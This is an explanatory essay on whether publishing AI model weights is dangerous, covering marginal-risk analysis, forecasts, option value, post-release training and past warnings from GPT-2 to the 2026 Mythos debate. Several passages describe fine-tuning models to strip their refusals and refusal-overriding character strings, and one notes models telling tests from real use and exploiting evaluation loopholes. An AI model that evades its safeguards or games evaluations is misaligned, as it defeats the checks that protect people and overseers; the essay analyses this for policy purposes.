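# Open release of AI models: present harm, capability trends and the case for concern

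## What do "open release", "present harm" and "trend-based risk" mean?

Open release means publishing a trained AI model so that anyone can download and run it without going through the company that made it. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released models this way. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its Claude models on computers it controls and sells access to them. Supporters value open release because it lets researchers inspect the models and lets small firms and poorer countries adapt them cheaply.

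Some critics of open release worry about misuse because they think particular models already in circulation are dangerous. Others grant that today's open models add little danger, but object because capabilities are rising quickly and nobody can recall a model once it is released. These positions need different evidence, and people often switch between them without noticing.

### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

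A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the billions of numbers in that function that determine what it produces for a given input. Training means adjusting these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the result is just a file. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, noted that the weights of models at the time usually took up less than 256 gigabytes. When Meta tried to restrict its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody leaked the weights within a week.

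Anyone who has the file and a program to run it, which is easy to write, has the whole model. She can run it on her own machine or on rented servers, and by default its developer sees none of her requests. She can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples she chooses, such as medical notes, text in a minority language, or conversations in which the model complies with requests its developer trained it to refuse. Some safeguards are filters that developers add as separate code, and she can leave those out.

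She can also publish her altered copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can therefore misuse a stripped model without having the skill to strip it themselves, because one capable team can do the work for everybody. But they add that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk from altering them lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

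With a closed model, the customer sends a request, the company runs the model on its own system, and only the answer comes back. The company can watch for abuse, ban accounts, tighten a filter or switch the model off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run downloaded weights on their own computers, the model's developer could not have cut off their access by banning accounts.

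Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* against assuming that a closed release is safe in itself, because customers who fine-tune a closed model through the company's own service can weaken its safeguards too.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access. The table condenses them to four.

| Form of release | What a user can do | What the developer can still do |
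|---|---|---|
| Hosted application | Type requests into the company's own product | Monitor, filter, update or withdraw the model |
| Programming interface (API) | Build the model into other software and, with some companies, fine-tune it | All of that, and inspect the fine-tuning data |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Publish a better version and hope that people switch |
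| Fully open source | All of that, and study the training data and code | The same as with open weights |

Most downloadable models are not open source, though companies and journalists often call them that. Most open-weight models are released without their training data or training code, and some have restrictive licences. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other language models on its outputs. Without the training data, scientists cannot trace a model's biases to their origin. Withholding data and code and restricting the licence do little to prevent misuse, because the weights are enough to run and retrain the model, and a licence will not stop someone who is planning a crime.

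The argument is mainly about cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. A model might help people find flaws in software and break into hospitals, banks or power grids. The fear about biological weapons is that a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen they could not have made alone. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

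Loss of control does not fit easily into the debate about open weights. Kapoor and colleagues set AI takeover scenarios aside as speculative, and Tse and colleagues leave the risk out because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Most of the evidence therefore concerns deliberate misuse by people.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what people can already do with the internet, closed models and other existing tools. A chatbot that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds no marginal risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. Almost any useful tool can help a criminal, so a list of harmful things a model can do is weak evidence that releasing it would add risk. They adapted their six-step method from threat modelling in computer security.

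The analyst first defines the threat, specifying who would do what, by which route and with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because writing malicious software and searching for flaws in other people's software are different threats. The second step is to describe the risk that exists without open models, which is already considerable for the search for flaws. Attackers have long had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and defenders have to close every flaw because an attacker needs only one. The third step is to describe the existing defences. Firms layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run the same search tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report bugs.

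The analyst considers what open models add only at step four, and needs evidence to establish it. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no proof that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. At step five the analyst assesses how easily society could defend itself against any added risk. Defenders could also use language models, as Google was already doing in VirusTotal, its malware-detection service. At step six the analyst states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would invest in the best tools and keep better access to them than attackers, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attack. On this basis they rated the marginal risk low.

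The same six steps led to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But open image models let people with no skill make pictures of a chosen victim, many of the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and several incidents had already done clear harm. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and defending against it difficult. Open release had therefore caused at least one kind of harm by 2024, and the current dispute is about much larger harms.

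They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They said this made those studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had added risk, but not wrong.

The low rating for software flaws applies to the models of February 2024. CBS News reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, so the break-in does not show that open release adds risk, but it is reason enough to repeat the analysis.

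A marginal figure also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and criticises developers for being inconsistent about which one they use. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time without AI, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. Each model looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but the fifth doubles the attacker's success rate compared with the pre-AI baseline.

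Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Its last two steps do allow for future changes, so a trend can enter the assessment there. At step five, the analyst must anticipate how defences will change in response to a new risk. At step six, she states any forecasts of better abilities or cheaper computing, since these would change the assessment.

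### Three claims that sound alike

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, describes the risks of misuse as "growing less theoretical and more immediate". This could mean that some model is doing harm now, that one soon will, or that each release is making matters worse. Any one of these could be true without the others.

The present-harm claim is that publishing a particular model's weights is causing serious harm or is about to. The natural test is an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with the tools they would otherwise have. The testers should first fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and improve the hazardous skill, as a determined attacker would, because testing the model as shipped gives only a lower bound on what it can do. If the group with the model then does no better, and the study was large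 enough to detect a difference, the claim is doubtful for that model and task.

A large gap between the groups would support the claim, but how strongly depends on the task. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack, so a better score on a written test could mean little. Crimes that investigators trace to the model would be stronger evidence. A lack of known crimes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer of an open model cannot see how people use it.

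The forecast claim is that an open model of this kind will be dangerous by a stated date. Seger and colleagues argued along these lines in 2023. They granted that the models of the day arguably fell short of the most extreme risks, but advised developers to assume that the next generation could be different. They cited Anthropic, which thought that the help an unsafeguarded model could give to someone misusing biology was "likely small today" but could become real within two to three years. One can check that forecast, but it concerned models in general. Open models take time to match closed ones, a lag that Bengio and colleagues put at under a year in early 2026. Adding that lag puts the forecast date for open models in 2026 or 2027.

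Before the date arrives, test results that climb steadily towards a threshold named in advance count in a forecast's favour. A plateau counts against it, and so do improvements in society's defences that are fast enough to stop the ability being dangerous. If the date passes and no such open model exists, the forecast has failed. It is no objection that today's models are harmless, since the forecaster has already granted this. No evidence could refute a forecast that names neither a date nor an ability.

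The stepping-stone claim is that releasing harmless models now makes later danger worse than it would otherwise have been. There is evidence for one way this could happen. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that override a model's refusals, and found that the method also worked against closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Releases could also lead other companies to weaken their precautions. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks let them do this once a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker precautions.

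To confirm the stepping-stone claim, someone would have to show that an earlier release made some later danger come sooner or grow larger. Evidence that developers would have reached the same point anyway would count against it, as would evidence that the defences and safety research built on open models outweigh the help to attackers. Such evidence is hard to get because nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. The forecast and stepping-stone claims are both trend-based because they rest on where abilities are heading and can hold even if no current model does harm.

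Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a new model, Lark. A hospital's head of network security accepts only the present-harm claim. She thinks Lark lets criminals find a type of flaw that most hospitals have not patched. She expects hospitals to patch it within a year and AI progress to stall, so she doubts that any open model will be dangerous two years from now. She also doesn't blame the weaker models that came before Lark, because Lark's developer would have built it without them.

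A virologist accepts only the forecast. He has tested Lark and found it no more useful than a search engine, but he expects an open model to be able to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen by the end of 2028. He thinks withholding Lark would not delay this at all, because someone else will train the dangerous model.

A lawyer who drafts safety policy for a rival company accepts only the stepping-stone claim. She agrees that Lark hurts nobody, and she thinks the virologist's date is decades too early. But she has watched her employer cite Lark as a reason to loosen its safeguards. She believes that by the time dangerous models arrive, the industry will be used to taking fewer precautions.

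They would ask a government for different things. The security chief wants hosting sites to pull Lark while hospitals patch their systems, even though copies will survive elsewhere. The virologist would leave Lark alone and use the time until 2028 to screen DNA orders, stockpile medicines and agree on a test that later models must pass before release. The lawyer wants a rule that stops companies from using a rival's release as an excuse.

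## How does a rising trend become a reason for concern about models that are harmless today?

The virologist expects a dangerous open model by the end of 2028 and still has no objection to releasing Lark. Many people who share his forecast would object, because they think rising abilities already give developers a reason to hold back harmless models. Their argument needs a further premise that connects the forecast to Lark, since the forecast is about a later model.

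### The 2023 argument

Seger and colleagues set out an early version of the trend-based argument in detail. Stripped down, it goes like this:

1. Some AI models of the near future may be able to help people do extreme harm, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society.
2. Publishing the weights of such a model would probably help attackers more than defenders.
3. Nobody can take published weights back.
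4. Developers can get many of the benefits of open release by less risky means, such as giving outside researchers and auditors access or releasing a model in stages.
5. So developers should not publish the weights of some highly capable models, at least at first.

The trend supports the opening premise because models were getting more capable and a given level of ability was getting cheaper to reach. GPT-3, the strongest model of June 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train. By September 2022, a developer could in theory match it for $450,000. Someone who downloads a model doesn't pay for training at all. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while a user could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour.

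Abilities have kept rising since. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also think progress could plausibly slow or level off before 2030, in which case the argument's opening premise might be false.

The premise about attackers and defenders is easier to dispute, because with ordinary software the opposite is usually true. When somebody publishes a flaw in a web browser, attackers would probably have found it anyway, the repair usually works completely, and most users get it through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues, drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, think AI models are different. Attackers learn much from published weights that they could not easily have learned otherwise. Researchers often don't know what inside a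 model causes a fault, so their repairs are slow and partial. And criminals have good reason to refuse an update that removes an ability they want. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative and expect the balance to vary from model to model.

The argument gives no reason to oppose the open release of the models of 2023. Seger and colleagues thought open release had done much more good than harm up to then. They also expected that some models too risky to publish at first would become safe to publish once society had better defences. Bengio and colleagues accept that when a model is too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of releasing it may outweigh the added risk.

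A rising trend in capability is not, on its own, a reason to withhold a model that is harmless today. Suppose a developer trains one model a year, and the sixth will be able to help somebody start an epidemic. The developer has good reason to keep the sixth model's weights private, but can still release the second, because releasing one model's weights doesn't require releasing another's.

A critic who objects to the second model has to say what releasing it would do. The developer may have misjudged the model and be unable to correct the mistake. Later training may make the model dangerous, or its release may add a little to an already growing total. Releasing it may also help make open release a habit that governments find hard to break, especially since rules take years to write.

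### Release cannot be undone

A developer can open a closed model later but can't close it again afterward. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of managing risk from open weights.

Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which is a real obstacle for many casual misusers, although determined ones can still find copies. Deletion therefore gives some protection against harms that many careless people commit, such as making fake sexual images, but very little against a harm that one determined group could cause alone.

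Economists worked out in the 1970s why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A government that preserves a forest can still build on it later, but it can't get the forest back after building. If the government expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has an additional value, called option value, because the government can act on what it learns. Option value exists even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome and not about risk.

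Suppose an AI developer has finished a model and can either release it now or spend a year testing it first. Having the model public is worth *b* during that year and *V* over all later years. The model is dangerous with probability *p*, in which case releasing it does harm *L*. Testing will reveal whether it is dangerous, and if it is, the developer will never release it.

Releasing now is worth *b* + *V* − *pL* on average. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*V*, because the developer gets the later benefit only if the model turns out to be safe. Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

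*p*(*L* − *V*) > *b*.

The left side is the average gain from testing. When the model is dangerous, the developer avoids the harm but gives up the later benefit. The right side is the loss from a year's delay. Let *b* be 1, *V* be 10 and *L* be 500.

| | 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10.5 | 6 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 9.99 | 9.9 |

Releasing now is better at 0.1% and waiting is better at 1%, with the two equally good at about 0.2%. At 1%, releasing now still has an expected value of 6, so a developer that asked only whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harm would release the model and give up the extra 3.9 expected from waiting.

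But waiting helps only if the developer learns something from it. If the year of testing reveals nothing, the developer faces the same 1% gamble at the end, now worth 5 instead of 6 because a year's benefit has been lost. Waiting also doesn't help if somebody else is about to release an equally dangerous model, because the harm then happens whether or not this developer waits.

Waiting can be the better choice even if the tests are imperfect. Suppose testers catch a fraction *s* of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then better when *sp*(*L* − *V*) exceeds *b*, which in the 1% case means catching slightly more than a fifth of dangerous models. Even that may be hard to guarantee, because Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

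Developers can also reduce the benefit lost by waiting. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, did this with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, vetted security firms tested the model first, then customers got access through the company's own service, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. If such an arrangement preserved 70% of the benefit of early release, the loss from delay would fall from 1 to 0.3, and waiting would be better whenever the chance of danger was above roughly 0.06%.

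Nobody knows the real values of these quantities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. Two people who agree on everything else in the example can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one puts *p* at 0.1% and the other at 1%.

If *p* is zero, waiting loses *b* and gains nothing. Irreversibility is therefore no reason to withhold a model known to be harmless, and a critic who relies on it has to give some reason to doubt that the model is harmless. One reason, given by Seger and colleagues, is that abilities have often appeared unexpectedly, and developers have sometimes discovered them only after deployment. Another is that even if the developer is right about the model today, people may find new ways to train it that make it harmful within a year.

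### Later training can add abilities

Testers can try only the methods that exist at the time. Some critics illustrate this problem with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Two months later OpenAI introduced o1, a closed "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of working before it answers a hard question. In early 2025 researchers found that about a thousand worked solutions could be enough to teach an existing model to do the same.

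The critics concluded that anyone could now cheaply turn Llama into a reasoning model, something nobody outside the leading companies knew how to do when Meta released Llama. They think a release should be judged by how much computing power went into training the model, not by the abilities testers can find at the time, since later methods will bring out whatever the weights make possible.

They were right that Llama could become a reasoning model, but it took more work than they suggested. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how NVIDIA built one, called LN-Ultra, from the 405B weights. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked LN-Ultra the most intelligent open model.

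NVIDIA cut the model down to 253 billion weights to make it run faster. It then restored lost performance by training the smaller model to imitate a stronger one and by training it on more text, using about 150 billion word fragments in all. Next, it trained the model on worked solutions, many of them written by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A short final stage made the model better at following instructions.

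NVIDIA used about 33 million examples in the later stages of training, nearly 4 million of which included reasoning. The company acknowledged studies suggesting that small datasets are enough, especially in mathematics. But in its own programming experiments, performance kept improving as the dataset grew from 25,000 to 736,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off.

The start-up Nous Research made another reasoning model from the same Llama weights. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 5 million training examples and 71,616 hours of computing on NVIDIA's B200 chips. Assuming a chip rents for $5 an hour, the computing would have cost about $360,000, not counting staff or the cost of producing the data. Few individuals could afford this, but it is tiny next to the cost of developing a leading model.

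Smaller models can also improve a great deal. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) describes a model made by training Alibaba's public Qwen2.5-32B further on publicly available questions. In its developers' own tests, the model beat much larger ones on several reasoning benchmarks.

Later training has limits. *DiffCoT* (2026) improves a model by comparing its better attempts at a problem with its worse ones. On an American school mathematics competition, Llama3-8B solved no problems, and even repeated attempts produced too few correct answers to learn from, so the researchers could not train it this way.

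A stronger teacher can sometimes overcome this obstacle by supplying the correct solutions. NVIDIA's family includes a reasoning model with only 8 billion weights, also derived from Llama. But the need for a teacher weakens the critics' argument. Both NVIDIA and Nous Research used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could already download. Upgrading Llama therefore added only the upgraded model's improvements over R1. In NVIDIA's case, these were better scores and a model that was cheaper to run.

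Old weights would matter more if new releases stopped. If governments banned open release in 2027, the best weights available to people outside the closed companies would be those already in circulation, and new training methods would increase what those people could do with them. A critic who worries that released models will be improved later should therefore worry most about the last few released before such a ban.

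None of these results concerns weapons, and success in mathematics may not carry over to them. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so developers can generate millions of examples and reinforce the correct ones. Checking a step in growing a virus requires a laboratory. Finding flaws in software is closer to mathematics, because a computer can often test whether an attack works. So there is more reason to expect later training to add hacking skills than laboratory skills.

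A model can also gain abilities from the software around it. Seger and colleagues describe ChemCrow, which connects a language model to 17 chemistry tools. Its developers said it helps expert chemists and lowers the barrier for non-experts. People can connect tools to a closed model too, but the company that runs the model can cut off their access.

Tse and colleagues would test a fine-tuned version of an open model, and would also treat the model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, partly because so many people can modify it. The lower threshold leaves some margin, but how much to leave for methods that nobody has invented is guesswork.

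Training compute is not obviously a better basis for regulation than testing, although it would let a regulator set a limit before anyone had discovered the relevant methods. LN-Ultra did better than its parent with far fewer weights, and *AM-Thinking-v1* describes a model with 32 billion weights outperforming much larger ones. A limit based on the size of the original training run could therefore miss a small model that later becomes very capable and catch large ones that never become dangerous.

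Tse and colleagues also want developers to test again whenever training methods change substantially. If the weights are already public, developers can use a bad result to warn defenders, but they can't recall the weights.

### Small additions accumulate

Small additions can together double a risk, as in the earlier example of five successive models. Bengio and colleagues also warn about this. This accumulation gives critics a reason to care about models that are nearly harmless, but not about models that add no risk.

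Suppose, as an invented example, that each new release raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5% from its previous level. After fifteen releases, the risk is about 2.08 times the starting level (1.05^15). The increases also grow, from 5% of the original risk at the first release to almost 10% at the fifteenth.

The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring any increases. If the limit were one and a half times the original risk, the first eight releases in the example would pass and the ninth would not. The ninth developer could fairly object that its model was no worse than the others. A limit on total risk therefore needs some way of dividing the allowed increase among developers, or they will race to release their models before it is used up.

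Measuring the effect of each new model separately is nearly impossible. Suppose 10% of people can complete a dangerous task with existing tools, and a new model raises this to 10.5%. By the standard formula, an uplift study would need about 58,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Roughly fifteen such releases would raise the rate from 10% to 20%, and a study would need only about 200 people in each group to detect that rise. It is therefore far more practical to compare each new model with a fixed baseline than with the previous model.

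Harm doesn't always accumulate across releases. A model that does only what an earlier open model already did adds almost none, however many companies publish one like it. Benefits also accumulate. If every release does more good than harm, so do all fifteen together, and a critic has to explain why the total should worry anyone. One reason may be that harm grows faster than the number of attacks. A hospital network might cope with twice as many attacks but collapse under four times as many.

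Better defences can also cancel the increase. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, after fifteen rounds it will be about 4% lower than at the start. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes this point without the numbers. Tse and colleagues also hold that the same model can be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one. They add that open weights can help defenders, who can adapt a model and run it on their own systems. Whether defenders improve fast enough has to be measured for each kind of attack.

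Accumulation also makes it risky to judge a model by how far it trails the frontier. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for releases well below the most capable closed models. But as the frontier moves, a model could be well below it and still be more dangerous than anything that existed when the rule was written. For this reason, Seger and colleagues use the term "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" models. Tse and colleagues partly address the problem by asking developers to review periodically whether rising capabilities have changed the right threshold for release.

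### Three conclusions and what they need

The mildest conclusion is that governments and developers should measure what models can do and prepare for dangerous abilities. That conclusion requires only that progress has a reasonable chance of producing such abilities and that preparation takes time. It doesn't depend on withholding any model, so it holds even if other companies release theirs anyway.

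Preparation can also make later open release safer. In the invented example, waiting was better than immediate release when the chance of danger was 1% and the harm was 500. If vaccines, patched software and other defences reduced the harm to 100, immediate release would be slightly better.

A second conclusion is that developers should withhold models above some threshold of ability and release the rest. Seger and colleagues recommend roughly this. Tse and colleagues propose a version with three zones. Developers release green models in full, restrict access to yellow ones or release them in stages, and suspend the release of red ones until somebody has evaluated them again.

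A threshold of this kind depends on release being irreversible and helping attackers more than defenders. It also requires tests that detect danger in time and allow for the effects of later training. It works only if attackers can't obtain the withheld ability and the total risk from models below the threshold remains tolerable.

People who accept a threshold can still disagree about models that nobody has tested properly. Seger and colleagues advise developers to prefer other kinds of release if they find that a model poses significant threats that its benefits don't outweigh. *Beyond the Binary*, by contrast, would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Under that rule, a harmless model might stay closed for lack of evidence.

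The most far-reaching conclusion is that developers should stop releasing capable open models now, even those that pass today's tests. Defending it requires a reason to think that passing isn't enough. One reason would be that later training is likely to add dangerous skills to these particular models, but so far the evidence from Llama and Qwen is about mathematics, science and programming. Another would be that the combined risk from released models is already near the acceptable limit, but showing this would require setting that limit and measuring the total risk.

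A ban on release also has to be worth the benefits it gives up. With the invented numbers, its supporters must think that an ordinary new model has more than a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If the chance is above 2.2%, the expected harm of release exceeds all the benefits, and they can object even if they would learn nothing by waiting. Between 0.2% and 2.2%, their case depends on learning something during the delay, so they need to say who will do the testing and what result would end the ban.

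## Have earlier warnings about open models come true?

Anyone who wants to stop the release of models that pass today's tests has to estimate how likely those models are to be dangerous. One way to judge such estimates is to check how earlier ones turned out. People have warned about releasing language models since 2019, so some of the warnings have had time to come true.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model was weak by current standards. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. But OpenAI considered the quality of the model's writing unprecedented and decided not to publish the full model.

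The company listed possible malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It didn't claim to know that the model would do serious harm. It knew other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications. It also said that concerns of this kind "may grow over time".

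When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model, the reaction among academics who work on language was largely negative, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported the decision. It argued that although Photoshop had existed for years, fake media had never been so easy to make, and people had never relied so much on social media to learn what was true.

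In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version released | OpenAI's view at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | The full model could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 345 million | Riskier than the smallest version but much less so than the full one, and many others could already build its equal |
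| August | 774 million | The full model would follow in a few months unless misuse or a partner's findings changed the plan |
| 5 November | 1.558 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

By November, OpenAI had concluded that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, that the model could be fine-tuned for misuse, and that its output was hard to detect (Synced, 2019). OpenAI had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases of it.

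This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI reported it on the day it released the full model, so the nine months with little sign of misuse tested only the smaller versions. OpenAI also said that it couldn't be aware of every threat. On the other hand, it had feared large-scale misuse, which is hard to hide completely. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report on the release, also acknowledges that other researchers reproduced GPT-2, so OpenAI's restraint can't fully explain why so little misuse was seen.

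OpenAI learned from the staged release, for example, that text from larger models was harder to tell from human writing. MIT Technology Review reported that the company thought both the staging and its partnerships with outside researchers were worth repeating.

OpenAI also warned about later models. In August 2019 it wrote that the problems with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time", and in November it said misuse would become more likely as the generated text became more reliable and coherent. These warnings were about a trend, so events in 2019 could not have refuted them.

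### The biological warnings of 2023

By 2023 the worry had moved from fake news to pandemics. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected some of the headlines, including Vox's warning that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy".

The study that bears most directly on open weights is *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The researchers held a hackathon in which participants posed as attackers and tried to find out how to obtain and release a pandemic virus. Participants entered openly malicious requests into two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B side by side, the "Base" model and a "Spicy" version that had been retrained to stop it refusing. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological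 weapons, however well the developer had safeguarded those models.

Comparing the two copies can show how much difference the retraining made, but not how much Llama 2 helped, because no third group worked with only a search engine and the internet. The participants might have found everything they learned with a few searches. The exercise also tested only whether people could get information, and a person with good instructions still has to do the laboratory work. In *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Semafor that the physical side would remain very difficult even with an AI tool tuned for biology.

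The lack of an internet-only group matters less if the study is read as a warning about future models, as its title suggests. People who can strip the refusals from Llama 2 can probably strip them from its successors too, which supports part of the forecast. But the forecast also assumes that later models will know enough to make a difference in practice, and a test of a single model can't establish a trend. That would require running the same test on several generations of models, with an internet-only group each time, to see whether the gap between the groups grew.

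In *Propaganda or Science*, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models, and judged that none gave good support for the paper's conclusion. The best were statements by Anthropic about tests whose data nobody outside the company could see. The rest relied on one experiment that, like the Llama 2 hackathon, had no control group. 1a3orn called the result an "illusion of evidence", meaning that readers see a long list of references and assume there are measurements behind it.

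If 1a3orn was right, there was little public evidence in 2023 for a ban on biological grounds, and the people making the forecast hadn't yet given outsiders much reason to believe them. The forecast could still be correct. Anthropic's forecast at least included a date, but that date is only now arriving for open models, so it is too early to call the forecast a failure.

### Mythos, and Lambert's second thoughts

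In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model that was very good at finding flaws in software, and gave access to only a few partners. Some people argued that an open model would be able to do the same before the world's computer systems were ready. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied the same week in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*.

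He noted that people had also called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that "both of these waves came and went". He thought the people behind the new wave of warnings made two mistakes. They assumed that the gap between open and closed models would stay the same, whereas he expected open models to fall further behind in general ability. They also turned a worry about one skill into a case against open models of every kind.

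He also doubted that many people could use an open Mythos. He guessed that it would take about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, though he warned against relying on the figure. That cost, over $3.6 million a year, would stop a bored teenager but might not stop a criminal gang or a government.

But Lambert took the concern about Mythos more seriously than the earlier one about GPT-2. The fear about GPT-4 had been mostly hypothetical, he wrote, while the weakness of existing computer networks was "far more tangible". He expected open models to stay fairly close to the frontier in programming, the skill he thought mattered most for hacking, so his first objection is weakest for the most dangerous capability. He allowed that cyberattacks might be what makes releasing a capable text model "morally grey". He also said he didn't know how far defenders could get in repairing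 the world's important software during a few months of private access to Mythos.

Within months, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered as capable as Mythos in the relevant respects. In early autumn, more than a month after that release, he wrote that there was little public sign that anything had changed. He also said that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more break-ins but no sudden change in the level of risk. In his view, those who warned about current open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction, and it looked likely to be wrong.

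After a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws in October, readers quoted Lambert's own words back to him. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) reviewed what his opponents had said. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout if such abilities spread "could be severe". Lambert found both statements exaggerated. Some critics told him that AI safety people had never predicted a true disaster, and he replied that what matters is how the public hears the warnings.

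He largely stood by his claim, but he was "nervous about it" and pointed out that he is no security expert. One reason was that finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in the Firefox browser. That is alarming, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. He also noted that the disruption had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and that public infrastructure was still working. He saw even a report that emergency security teams were under strain as evidence of "the system working", since people were finding and fixing flaws. He also thought open models were helping to keep attack and defence in balance.

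He did concede that "fine" had been too vague and had undersold what was coming for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He also felt he should have given more credit to those in the safety community who had soberly predicted a new era of instability.

His claim about April is still unproven. Anthropic's partners and other defenders had months to repair software before GLM-5.3 came out, but would have had none if Mythos had leaked on the day it was announced. The calm after GLM-5.3 is therefore poor evidence about releasing such a model without that head start.

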